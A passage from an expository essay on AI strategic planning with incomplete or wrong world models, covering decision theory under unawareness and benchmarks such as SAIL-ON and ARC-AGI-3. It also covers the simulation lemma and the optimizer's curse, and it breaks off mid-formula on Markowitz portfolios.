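Self-play can cope with an environment that reacts, at least in two-player zero-sum games, because the practice opponent improves along with the program. Branch-and-bound fails if the table holds only one fixed response from each rival, since rivals who see the plan may respond differently. An ordinary SAT solver has a similar problem because it looks for one set of values, not an answer to every possible reply.

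If part of the state is hidden, AlphaZero's search has no definite position to start from, and programs for poker and Stratego needed different methods. A scheduler can plan separately for each possible state, but 20 unknown yes-or-no facts give about a million possible states.

If the rules are unknown or wrong, all three methods fail, and their output doesn't show it. The SAT solver still returns a valid proof from its clauses, the scheduler still certifies that no schedule is shorter than nine hours, and the self-play program still gets better at beating its earlier versions.

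## Planning when some possibilities are not on the list

A table of rules can be wrong because one of its numbers is wrong or because an entry is missing. Premise 2 of the specification thesis, that a strategist starts without a complete and correct model, is strongest when an entry is missing. An analyst who doubts a number can try a range of values, but nobody can do that for an event they haven't thought of.

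### Unknown odds and unknown outcomes

Roulette players know every possible result and its probability, a situation economists call risk. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, in which people have no sound basis for calculating a probability, and argued that business decisions typically involve uncertainty.

Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat the two differently. His urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If people can bet on red or on black for the same prize, most choose red. If they can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", most choose black or yellow. The first choice implies that red is more probable than black:

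*P*(red) > *P*(black)

The second implies the opposite, since yellow appears on both sides and cancels out:

*P*(black) + *P*(yellow) > *P*(red) + *P*(yellow)

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. People seem to prefer the bets whose odds they know, which are one in three for red and two in three for black or yellow.

Ellsberg's bettors don't know all the odds, but they do know that the ball will be red, black or yellow. Economists call it unawareness when someone's list of possible outcomes is incomplete, as the bettors' would be if the urn also held a green ball that nobody had mentioned. The appliance firm has both problems. Its 0.3 chance that the market leader will match a price cut is little more than a guess, and its spreadsheet doesn't include the arrangement a distributor will propose next spring.

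### Savage's small worlds

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty requires a full list of possibilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if they had assigned a probability to every state of the world and were maximising their average utility. When new evidence arrives, they follow Bayes' rule. In the simplest case, they delete the states that the evidence rules out and scale up the probabilities of the rest.

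Savage meant the theory only for small worlds. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by his son, quotes the two proverbs he used to explain this, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." Someone who always looked before leaping would have to choose one policy today for the rest of their life, covering everything that might happen. Savage called this utterly ridiculous and thought people couldn't even plan a picnic or play chess that way.

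Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains what looking before you leap involves. People start from gut feelings, work out what they would believe after each piece of evidence they might receive, and adjust their opinions until none conflict. Savage did this when he learned that his answers to a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais were inconsistent. The method works only if people can consider all the possible evidence beforehand.

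Chess is hard to classify because Binmore counts a game as a small world almost by definition, while Savage put chess out of reach. Savage's objection, like Simon's, was mainly about the amount of calculation required, an obstacle that faster computers reduce, so it supports premise 2 less than the phrase "small world" suggests. A missing possibility is a different problem. Binmore points out that nobody would expect Isaac Newton to have considered that a photon might be in two places at once, and more calculation with Newton's own laws would not have suggested it.

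### The qualification problem

AI researchers ran into the problem of missing possibilities when they tried to write down common sense. To state when a rowboat will get someone across a river, a programmer has to require that the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken, and fit each other. However long the list, someone can think of another condition. McCarthy called this the qualification problem in his 1980 paper *Circumscription*.

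McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, illustrated this problem with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagined a listener who suggests walking to a bridge, because the puzzle doesn't rule one out, and then using a helicopter. When told the intended solution, the listener objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

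McCarthy's remedy was a rule that lets a program draw conclusions its facts don't prove. The program assumes that a boat works unless something prevents it, and that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If a leak is later added to those facts, the program withdraws the conclusion that the boat works. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise never invalidates a proof.

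This rule lets a program act without finishing the list by assuming that nothing unmentioned exists. McCarthy acknowledged that this assumption is a convention in puzzles but a guess at a real river. Some of his colleagues wanted to give the bridge a small probability instead. He replied that people settle on the normal reading before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they usually have no set of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

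Language models sometimes fail to recognise that an action's preconditions already hold, and sometimes invent extra ones. *ProRAC* (2025) links these errors to the qualification problem, but they concern conditions that the problem description supplies. A model that never made them would still have no complete list of what could sink a boat.

### Keeping the old odds after a discovery

Once a surprise has happened, the planner needs new probabilities, and Bayes' rule cannot supply them. It can only redistribute probability among possibilities already on the list, and anything that started at zero stays there. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for the opposite case, in which the list grows. If *s* and *t* are two of the old states, π is the planner's probability before the discovery and π* the probability afterwards, then

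π*(*s*) / π*(*t*) = π(*s*) / π(*t*).

Adding the new state lowers the probability of each old state by the same proportion, so their relative odds don't change. Karni and Vierø derive this from standard assumptions about consistent choice, plus the assumption that a discovery doesn't change how someone ranks two plans that differ only in the old states.

One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably considered that he might sink, turn back or reach India, but not that he might find a new continent. The probabilities and payoffs in the table are invented, and staying at home has a payoff of zero.

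| Outcome of sailing | Payoff | Before the discovery | New outcome at 5% | New outcome at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | −100 | 20% | 19% | 18% |
| Turn back | −10 | 50% | 47.5% | 45% |
| Reach India | 60 | 30% | 28.5% | 27% |
| Find a continent | 100 | not listed | 5% | 10% |
| **Average payoff** | | **−7** | **−1.65** | **3.7** |

The odds of sinking, turning back and reaching India are 2 to 5 to 3 in every column, so the rule permits all the columns. But the next captain should stay at home at 5% and sail at 10%. The decision changes at about 6.5%, and the rule gives no reason to choose a figure above or below that. It also doesn't determine the payoff of 100, since the theorem carries over only the utilities of the old outcomes.

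The gap grows with the number of available actions, because a state in this theory specifies what every action would lead to. Two actions with two possible results each make four states, and adding a third possible result makes nine. If the appliance firm has four ways of entering the market and five possible results for each, it has 5⁴ = 625 states. A sixth result makes 1,296, and the rule leaves it to the firm to divide probability among the 671 new states.

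Keeping the old odds can also be a mistake. A continent across the route makes it much harder to reach India by sailing west, so the 2 to 5 to 3 odds should change too. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives a more general rule that also covers discoveries that eliminate old possibilities. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the discovery eliminates none. To apply the general rule here, a planner still has to know enough geography to work out what the discovery eliminates.

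### Three defences, tried on Columbus

A planner could add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", to the list and reserve some probability for it. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory in this direction by giving the decision maker a probability of discovering an unknown outcome and a utility for outcomes that nobody can yet describe. But both numbers represent how someone chooses, and a person can choose consistently while being badly wrong about how often surprises happen.

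When the same kind of event repeats, planners can use past records to estimate the probability of an outcome that isn't on their list. A biologist who has caught 1,000 fish, including 20 species caught only once, can put the chance that the next fish belongs to a new species at about 20 in 1,000, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. An insurer with thousands of claims could do something similar. Columbus could not, because he had no series of Atlantic crossings to count.

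Columbus did have a catch-all in his contract. In 1492 the Spanish crown promised him offices and a share of the trade in whatever islands and mainlands he might discover, so the wording didn't depend on his reaching Asia. The catch-all was useful for claiming a reward, although his heirs spent decades in court over how far it applied. But it didn't help him recognise what he had found, and he took the coast for part of Asia. To test "something else" against the sight of an unfamiliar coast, a navigator must know how probable such a coast would be if "something else" were true, and the phrase is too vague to determine that probability.

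The most ambitious defence is to put everything on the list. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. A program *L* bits long gets a starting weight of 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves the weight. The planner predicts by adding up the weights of the programs whose output matches the record so far. This weighted list, known as a universal prior, includes every process that a computer could simulate. If a *K*-bit program can compute the true probabilities of a sequence of yes-or-no observations, the expected squared errors of all the predictions add up to at most about 0.35 × *K*, so the errors must eventually shrink towards zero.

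No computer can carry out the full calculation, and the weights depend on the programming language. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many of the errors come early, which matters to a planner who gets only one voyage. Still, the idea does fairly well in Columbus's case. Eratosthenes had estimated the Earth's size well some 1,700 years earlier, but Columbus relied on a figure that was much too small. Anyone who reasoned better from the same books could have concluded that India was too far for his ships, and would have had to leave some probability for land in between. Computation could therefore have improved the model considerably, contrary to a strict reading of premise 3, although no library in Spain held enough evidence to locate the coast.

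A planner can get some of this benefit without listing every program. Other people often know of possibilities that a planner has overlooked, and language models have learned from a large share of what people have written. Karni and Vierø write that Columbus could not have included a new continent among the consequences of his voyage, but the Greek scholar Crates of Mallus had made a globe with three hypothetical landmasses in the second century BC. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) describes a robot planner that uses a language model to suggest missing objects, attributes and effects of actions, and adds them to its own model as hypotheses. The appliance firm could ask a language model for arrangements that distributors have proposed elsewhere.

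The last defence is to keep options open, as Savage's second proverb advises, which doesn't require a list of possibilities. Columbus sailed with three ships in 1492. The largest ran aground that December, and he went home in a smaller one. He would have needed a spare ship whatever the cause of the loss, even if it was something he had never imagined. Similarly, the appliance firm could export for two years before building a factory.

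However, spare ships cost money, and a rival may take the market during those two years. The planner also needs some idea of what might go wrong to choose which options to keep. Karni and Vierø give syphilis as another unforeseen consequence of the discovery of the New World, and extra ships would not have protected Europe from it.

### What AI researchers have measured

DARPA, the US military's research agency, took up the problem in a programme called SAIL-ON. When DARPA (2019) announced it, the agency observed that AI systems excelled at games with rigid rules but adapted poorly to changing conditions. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), the programme ran until 2023, with ten teams building agents and six evaluating them. The builders could not see the surprises the evaluators were preparing, because they could then have designed their agents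 to handle those particular surprises. The evaluators sorted surprises into eight types. In chess, for example, captured pieces might re-enter the game after a delay, or every piece might move forward one square every three turns.

Monopoly was one of the test games. Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, entered an agent that looked only one move ahead. Deeper search would have been slow and would have needed a more accurate model of the other players. The agent instead scored each position with a formula containing the rents, the dice probabilities and other features of the game, and updated them when it noticed a change. In each trial it played 100 games against three simple opponents, and the evaluators changed something partway through. These are the results for the changes they rated hard:

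| Change | Trials in which the agent detected it | Games won | Games won by the best competing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| Attributes, such as rents | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Layout of the board | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| New classes of property or action | 48% | 29% | 43% |

When a rent changed, the agent could put a new number into its formula. But the formula might have no term for a new class of property, and the agent's win rate fell close to the 25% expected for each of four equal players. The competing agent was weaker at ordinary Monopoly but coped better with these changes. The first agent still won 82% of its games after layout changes that it usually failed to detect. Holder and colleagues likewise concluded from the whole programme that an agent can do well after a change without having identified it.

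Language models are much more flexible than those agents, but recent tests still show large drops in performance. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer and broke one unstated assumption in each, for instance by making a folder read-only. Each task kept its goal and remained solvable. On the easiest of three sets of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5, the best of the seven on the unchanged tasks, fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. Part of the drop is due to selection, because the researchers kept only changes that defeated the original solution.

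They then told the models exactly what had changed but not what to do about it. This one correct fact about the environment recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, which supports the specification thesis. But more computation also helped. GPT-5.4-mini's success on the changed tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort. Some of the extra reasoning probably went into working out what had changed, so it improved the model's understanding of the environment as well as its search. Models often noticed the change but did not always revise their strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised it in about 80% of their attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.

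*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a related problem, in which agents must infer a hidden rule by experiment and the rule changes without warning. None of the eight models scored above 70%, on a scale where random choices score zero and perfect ones 100. GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9%. Removing the rule change raised the average score by only 6.2 points, so most of the difficulty was in finding the rule in the first place. The agents also knew which four families the rule could belong to, so their situation was closer to Ellsberg's urn than to unawareness.

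All these experiments are limited because somebody had to think of the surprise. They can show how an agent copes with a possibility missing from its own list, but not with one that nobody has thought of. For a company, the first kind may well be more common, as when the distributor already knows what it is going to propose but the company hasn't considered it.

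## Learning the rules instead of being given them

If premise 3 of the specification thesis is correct and computation cannot replace observations, a program that starts without the rules should need many trials to learn them. Programs did need many trials a few years ago, but the number has since fallen sharply, at least in games.

### Ten years of Atari

In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that planned without the rules of the game. It received the legal moves in the current position but no rules for what they led to, so it learned a substitute made of three functions:

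- a representation function, which turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, *s*
- a dynamics function, which takes *s* and an action and returns a new list, *s′*, and a predicted reward
- a prediction function, which takes *s* and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applied the dynamics function three times, without making any moves in the real game. The numbers only had to be enough to predict rewards, results and good moves accurately, so they didn't have to describe a board and could leave out anything that didn't affect these, such as the scenery in a video game.

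MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. It learned the model it searched instead of being given one written by humans, but it did so by practising in the real game. For Atari, that took about 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

Better algorithms then greatly reduced the practice needed. In 2021 EfficientZero, a modified MuZero, had a median score slightly above the human benchmark on 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each.

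### From a rulebook to a program

MuZero began each game with no knowledge of other games. A language model has already learned from a great deal of writing about games, and it can write code. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) used this knowledge and coding ability to build what they call a code world model, a Python program that models a game. Their method has four steps.

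1. A simple player completes five games by choosing moves at random, and the system records every state, move, observation and reward.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads these records and a rulebook in ordinary English. It then writes a program with a function for each part of the model: the legal moves, what each move leads to, what each player sees, and the score.
3. The system turns every recorded move into tests. Given the state before the move, the program must reproduce what followed. If it fails, the language model reads the error message and attempts a repair. The system keeps several versions and favours those that pass the most tests or have had the fewest repairs. It stops when a version passes everything or the budget runs out.
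4. Before each move in a real match, a tree search runs 1,000 simulations inside the program and picks the most promising move.

The researchers tried this on ten two-player games. In five, both players can see everything: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon, and generalised versions of tic-tac-toe and chess. In the other five, some information is hidden: Leduc poker (a very small form of poker), a bargaining game, gin rummy, Quadranto and Hand of war. They invented Quadranto, Hand of war and the two generalised games, so the language model could not have seen code for those four.

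The agent beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games, all except Hand of war. Gemini played directly, with the same rulebook and the same five records as the agent. In the games without hidden information, the agent also did about as well as one that searched using the true rules, so the language model's programs were roughly as useful as the true rules.

The win at gin rummy is less impressive. The game's scoring has several stages, and even after 500 requests to the language model, the best program got only about three-quarters of the test moves right. The agent won mainly because Gemini 2.5 Pro was very weak at the game. Even a program that passes every test can be wrong about positions that five random games never reached, and lose.

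### When nobody turns the cards over

For the hidden-information games, the records in this first experiment included every player's cards. The agent couldn't see all of them during a match, but the language model could use them to check its program. Lehrach and colleagues then tried a harder "closed deck" version, in which the records contained only what one player saw and did.

Most of the tests in step 3 are then impossible, because nobody can compare the program's hidden states with the real ones. The researchers instead had the language model write a second function that takes a player's observations and constructs a complete history, including the deal, that could have produced them. The program replays this history, and the test passes if the replay produces the same observations. The rulebook prevents the language model from passing the test with a meaningless history.

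A pass shows only that the invented history is possible, not that it is true or even likely. On new games of bargaining, the agent passed 100% of these tests with open records but 67% with closed ones. In gin rummy, its pass rate fell from 54% to 10%. The agent still matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five games, and it did better at Hand of war than before, possibly because it could invent a simpler set of hidden states.

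The appliance firm is in the closed-deck position because it never sees its rivals' plans. It also lacks a rulebook, which code world models relied on heavily to rule out bad models. Code world models therefore weaken premise 3 more than premise 2. A computer can build a usable model from five games of random play, where MuZero needed years of practice, but only if someone can give it a description of the game.

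### How far ahead language models look

Lehrach and colleagues used a separate search program to do the planning. According to the specification thesis, search is the easier part of strategy, so it matters to the thesis whether a language model can plan without one.

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play each other at four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns. For the 14 models whose full written reasoning was available, they used another language model to list every line of play in that reasoning. For example, "If I take the centre, they block on the left" is a line two moves deep.

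The deepest line averaged 1.8 moves, compared with four to six for people in earlier research. Language models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for this. The researchers then tested which formula best predicted the chosen moves, and found that the language models largely ignored the consequences they had written out. For every model analysed, a formula that scored only the position immediately after each candidate move did better than one that used the whole line. When the two formulas disagreed, the first alone was right 1,236 times and the second alone 512 times.

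The comparison with people is rough, because researchers inferred people's search depths from their moves but counted the language models' from text. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, they had the complete rules of a small game and searched it poorly, so search was their bottleneck, the opposite of what the specification thesis predicts.

This weakness is easy to fix, however. An ordinary search program can look many moves ahead in four-in-a-row, and a language model that can write and run code can build one if it can state the rules precisely enough for a computer to execute. For general-purpose AI, search is therefore close to solved where the AI can write its model of the problem as a program, and much less so where that model exists only as loose prose.

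### Games with no rulebook and no stated goal

The players in both of those experiments received the rules, but the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test that withholds them. The test consists of 135 small video games, most of which the foundation keeps private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. An easy first level introduces the basic interaction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation included only games that at least two of them finished.

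The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is roughly the median for people who completed the level. An AI that takes 100 actions where people take 10 scores 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than people.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so an AI can reason between them for as long as it likes without lowering its score. Because the test penalizes observations but not computation, it is an unusually direct check on premise 3. If more thinking could not replace trials, a faster computer would hardly help.

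*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score was 0.51% when the test launched in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows a language model the game, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories.

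The table's last column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. In the standard-harness column, GPT-5.6 Sol's figure is its official score, and GPT-6 Astra's is the 62.7% that ARC Prize reported in September. Faisal (2026) reported the other three figures in *ARC Prize 2026* in December.

| Language model | Released in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
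| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is a large gain for two months. Many people compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those figures come from different harnesses.

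### Writing the game down

Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema that makes a language model work out a game in stages. The model first decides which patches of colour are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes them, tests the program against the whole record of play, and uses it to plan its moves.

Suppose pressing a key moves a red square three cells to the right. The language model writes this as a rule in a program, and the rule fits the first ten moves. On the eleventh, the square stops beside a grey line. The model adds a rule about grey lines, replays all eleven moves to check that the revised program reproduces them, then searches inside the program for a route around the line. The replay and the search use no actions, so the mistake wastes only one move.

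With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the 25 public games, compared with 13% with the official harness. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99%. These scores are somewhat inflated because whenever a game went badly, the researchers reran it with a stronger language model or more reasoning and kept the better score, which a company entering a market cannot do. The public games are also easier than the private ones, and harness designers can study them in advance.

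That last problem was serious in the spring. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers built after studying three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Part of the model of the game probably came from the researchers' own ideas about how such games work, and those ideas didn't fit every game.

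By September, a language model could work without this help. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, without being told to write a program for each game, represented the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. In one game, its notes recorded the level, which way a hub was facing and the lengths of the mechanism's parts. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

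This refutes the idea that a human must write the model, as well as a strong reading of premise 3, that reasoning can't reduce the need for trials. Astra still had to press the keys to find out what they did, but it learned more from each press than people did.

Astra may have had practice that people lacked. The foundation believes that AI developers had trained their models heavily on puzzles like those in its two earlier tests, perhaps by generating large numbers of them, and it warns that someone could do the same with games that resemble these. If that happened, part of Astra's efficiency came from earlier practice. A strategist could also benefit from practice on similar markets, but realistic markets are harder to generate in large numbers than small video games.

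### Why memory mattered so much

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but fail at puzzle games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to the official harness at the time. After every action, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move, and it lost more of the early evidence as a long game went on.

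OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

François Chollet, who devised the tests, accepted such settings as fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of it, but not to general settings available to every customer.

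Astra's results separate memory from reasoning more clearly. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". In the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 38.6% at medium. Extra reasoning helped a great deal when Astra had to reconstruct the game from its notes, but very little when it could keep what it had worked out. This fits the specification thesis, because a planner that already has a good model gains little from thinking harder about each move.

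It also suggests that an AI that kept a complete record would have a practical advantage over human organisations, which lose track of why they made decisions when people leave. Faisal reports that the winning research paper in ARC Prize's 2026 competition took this approach, giving a language model a full record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code.

### What the games leave out

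ARC-AGI-3 removes two of the five conditions that make the workshop easier than the market, since the player starts without knowing the rules or the goal. The games are still much easier than a market in other ways.

Because the same action in the same state always has the same result, one failed prediction is enough to prove a rule wrong, and a program that reproduces the entire record is probably close to right. Markets, however, are noisy. If the appliance firm cuts its price and sales fall, the cause could be a poor summer, so the firm would be foolish to discard its model after one bad month or to demand one that reproduces every past month exactly. An exact fit would mean attributing the effects of weather to strategy.

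Players can also undo a move, while a firm that has built a factory can only sell it at a loss. Players see the result of each action in the next picture, and the designers intended people to finish a game in about 20 minutes. The firm may wait three years to see whether its factory pays, and by then it will have changed its prices, its advertising and half its managers, so it won't know which of these decisions produced the result.

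Some objects in the games pursue goals, but a programmer fixed their behaviour in advance, and no opponent adapts its methods to the player. A model of the game therefore stays as accurate through the last level as it was when the player worked it out, except for new mechanics that later levels introduce.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive and was pleased to see an AI building explicit symbolic models, an approach he had recommended for years. He thought the key open question was how robust that ability is, and he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". His caution is reasonable, but sceptics could have said much the same in March about games with unstated rules, when the best score was 0.51%. The argument for caution therefore has to rest on the specific real-world conditions that these games still lack, of which noise is the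 easiest to quantify.

### The price of a small improvement

Suppose a company has two strategies for acquiring other firms. One succeeds 50% of the time and the other 55%, but the company doesn't know this and has to find out by trying both. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of trials it needs of each strategy is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

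The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.50 and 0.55, the first factor is about 7.85, the second is 0.4975 and the divisor is 0.0025. The result is about 1,560 trials of each strategy, or just over 3,100 in total.

How long this takes depends on how often the planner can repeat the trial. AlphaZero's rate comes from its chess training, and the other rates are invented but plausible.

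| Trial | Rate | Time for 3,100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's practice games | 1,400 a second | about 2 seconds |
| Visits to an online shop testing two page designs | 10,000 a day | about 7 hours |
| New branches of a large restaurant chain | 50 a year | about 62 years |
| Acquisitions by one large company | 2 a year | about 1,550 years |

A faster computer would not shorten the times in the last two rows. The company would also have to wait a few years after each acquisition to judge it, and the market would change many times before the experiment ended.

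Large differences are much easier to find. To distinguish a strategy that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time, the company needs only about 17 trials of each. A better planner could therefore discover mistakes that big from quite limited experience, if human strategists are making them. But if the remaining improvements are mostly small, the planner could not find them from so little experience, even if it reasoned perfectly about the results. This is a problem for Gwern's argument that small advantages compound. A chess program can test each small change thousands of times before keeping it, but a program running a company would have to rely on its reasoning to choose most small changes, and would not know which of them had helped.

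The calculation makes the company's position look worse than it is in one respect, because it counts only whether each trial succeeded or failed. Sales figures, staff departures and customers' complaints arrive sooner and carry more information. An AI that reads them may work out why an acquisition failed, and it can learn more from one failure it understands well than from a hundred it can't explain. Astra's efficiency came from this kind of reasoning, though in games where every result had a single definite cause.

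Other companies' experience also helps, since firms worldwide complete tens of thousands of acquisitions a year. But those firms didn't choose their strategies at random. If healthy companies tend to make bold acquisitions and struggling companies tend to make cautious ones, the bold strategy will look better whether or not it is, and more records of the same kind will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

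## What strong search does with a wrong model

A company that makes two acquisitions a year can't run thousands of trials, so it has to plan with a model that is partly wrong. According to premise 4 of the specification thesis, more search over such a model helps little or does harm. How much an error matters depends on how far ahead the planner looks, how many plans it compares, and whether its plans rely on the part of the model that is wrong.

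### How far a one per cent error can spread

Suppose a planner receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each period, and each reward is worth *g* times as much as the same reward one period earlier. If *g* is 0.99, no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − *g*) = 100. Suppose also that, whatever the planner does, the model puts at most a fraction *e* of the probability on the wrong next states. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far the model's estimate of a plan's value can be from the true value.

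Call the largest possible misjudgement *D*, and follow the plan for one step. At worst, the misplaced probability swaps a worthless state for one worth 1/(1 − *g*). That value arrives one period later, so the mistake is at most *g* · *e*/(1 − *g*). From the next state onwards, the model misjudges the rest of the plan by at most *D*, which also counts one period later. Therefore

*D* ≤ *g* · *e*/(1 − *g*) + *g* · *D*, which gives *D* ≤ *g* · *e*/(1 − *g*)².

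With *e* = 0.01 and *g* = 0.99, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100. The lemma is therefore consistent with a model being 99% right about every step and almost entirely wrong about a long plan.

This is a worst case, and the real worst case is only about half as bad. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the lemma lets the model misplace another 1% of probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. They tracked how much the model's forecast still overlaps with the truth. After *t* steps the overlap is at least (1 − *e*)^*t*, so with a 1% error it takes 69 steps to fall to a half. The largest possible misjudgement is then

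1/(1 − *g*) − 1/(1 − *g*(1 − *e*)),

or 49.75 for the same numbers. A machine that earns 1 in every period is enough to reach it. If the model treats the machine as indestructible, but it really has a 1% chance of breaking for good in each period, the model values it at 100 and its true value is 50.25. A planner that uses the model to choose between plans can lose up to twice the misjudgement, because the model may overrate the plan it chooses and underrate a better one.

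Most errors do much less damage. Somebody can usually repair the machine, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the model's error over the situations a plan leads to, so errors about situations the plan never reaches don't count. Errors also do much less damage over a shorter horizon. If *g* is 0.9, the same 1% error can shift a plan's estimated value by at most 0.83 out of 10, which is 8% of the maximum instead of 50%.

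### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The lemma covers every plan, including one picked at random. Search adds another problem, since a plan can score highest partly because the model overestimates its value.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect. Suppose an analyst compares several options that are all truly worth 0 and picks the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.

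| Options compared | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the best-looking option | 0 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| True value of that option | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row follows from a formula that Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. If *f* is the bell curve of a single estimate and *F*(*v*) is the chance that one estimate falls below *v*, the highest of *n* estimates averages

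∫ *v* · *n* · *F*(*v*)^(*n*−1) · *f*(*v*) d*v*.

Searching a thousand options instead of ten doubles the promised value and adds nothing to the real one.

The curse doesn't require the options to be equally good. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and that second estimate is right on average. Since the truly best option is worth at least as much as the chosen one, the chosen option's estimate is on average too high, or at best correct. An inflated estimate doesn't necessarily mean a bad choice, though. If three options are really worth −2, 0 and 2, the analyst still picks the best one 92% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by only 0.21 on average. With values of −1, 0 and 1, the analyst is right 73% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that last figure from 0.22, so the curse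 fades more slowly than they had thought as the options' true values spread apart.

Errors that all the options share do less harm. If the appliance firm has the exchange rate wrong, every plan for entering the country may look too good by a similar amount, and the firm can still choose the best of them. But it may wrongly decide to enter, because its estimate for staying at home doesn't contain the same error.

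### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

Investment provides a measured case in which search is not the difficulty. In 1952 Harry Markowitz proposed choosing the shares of a portfolio, *w*, to maximise

*w* · *μ* − (*c*/2) *w* · *Σw*,

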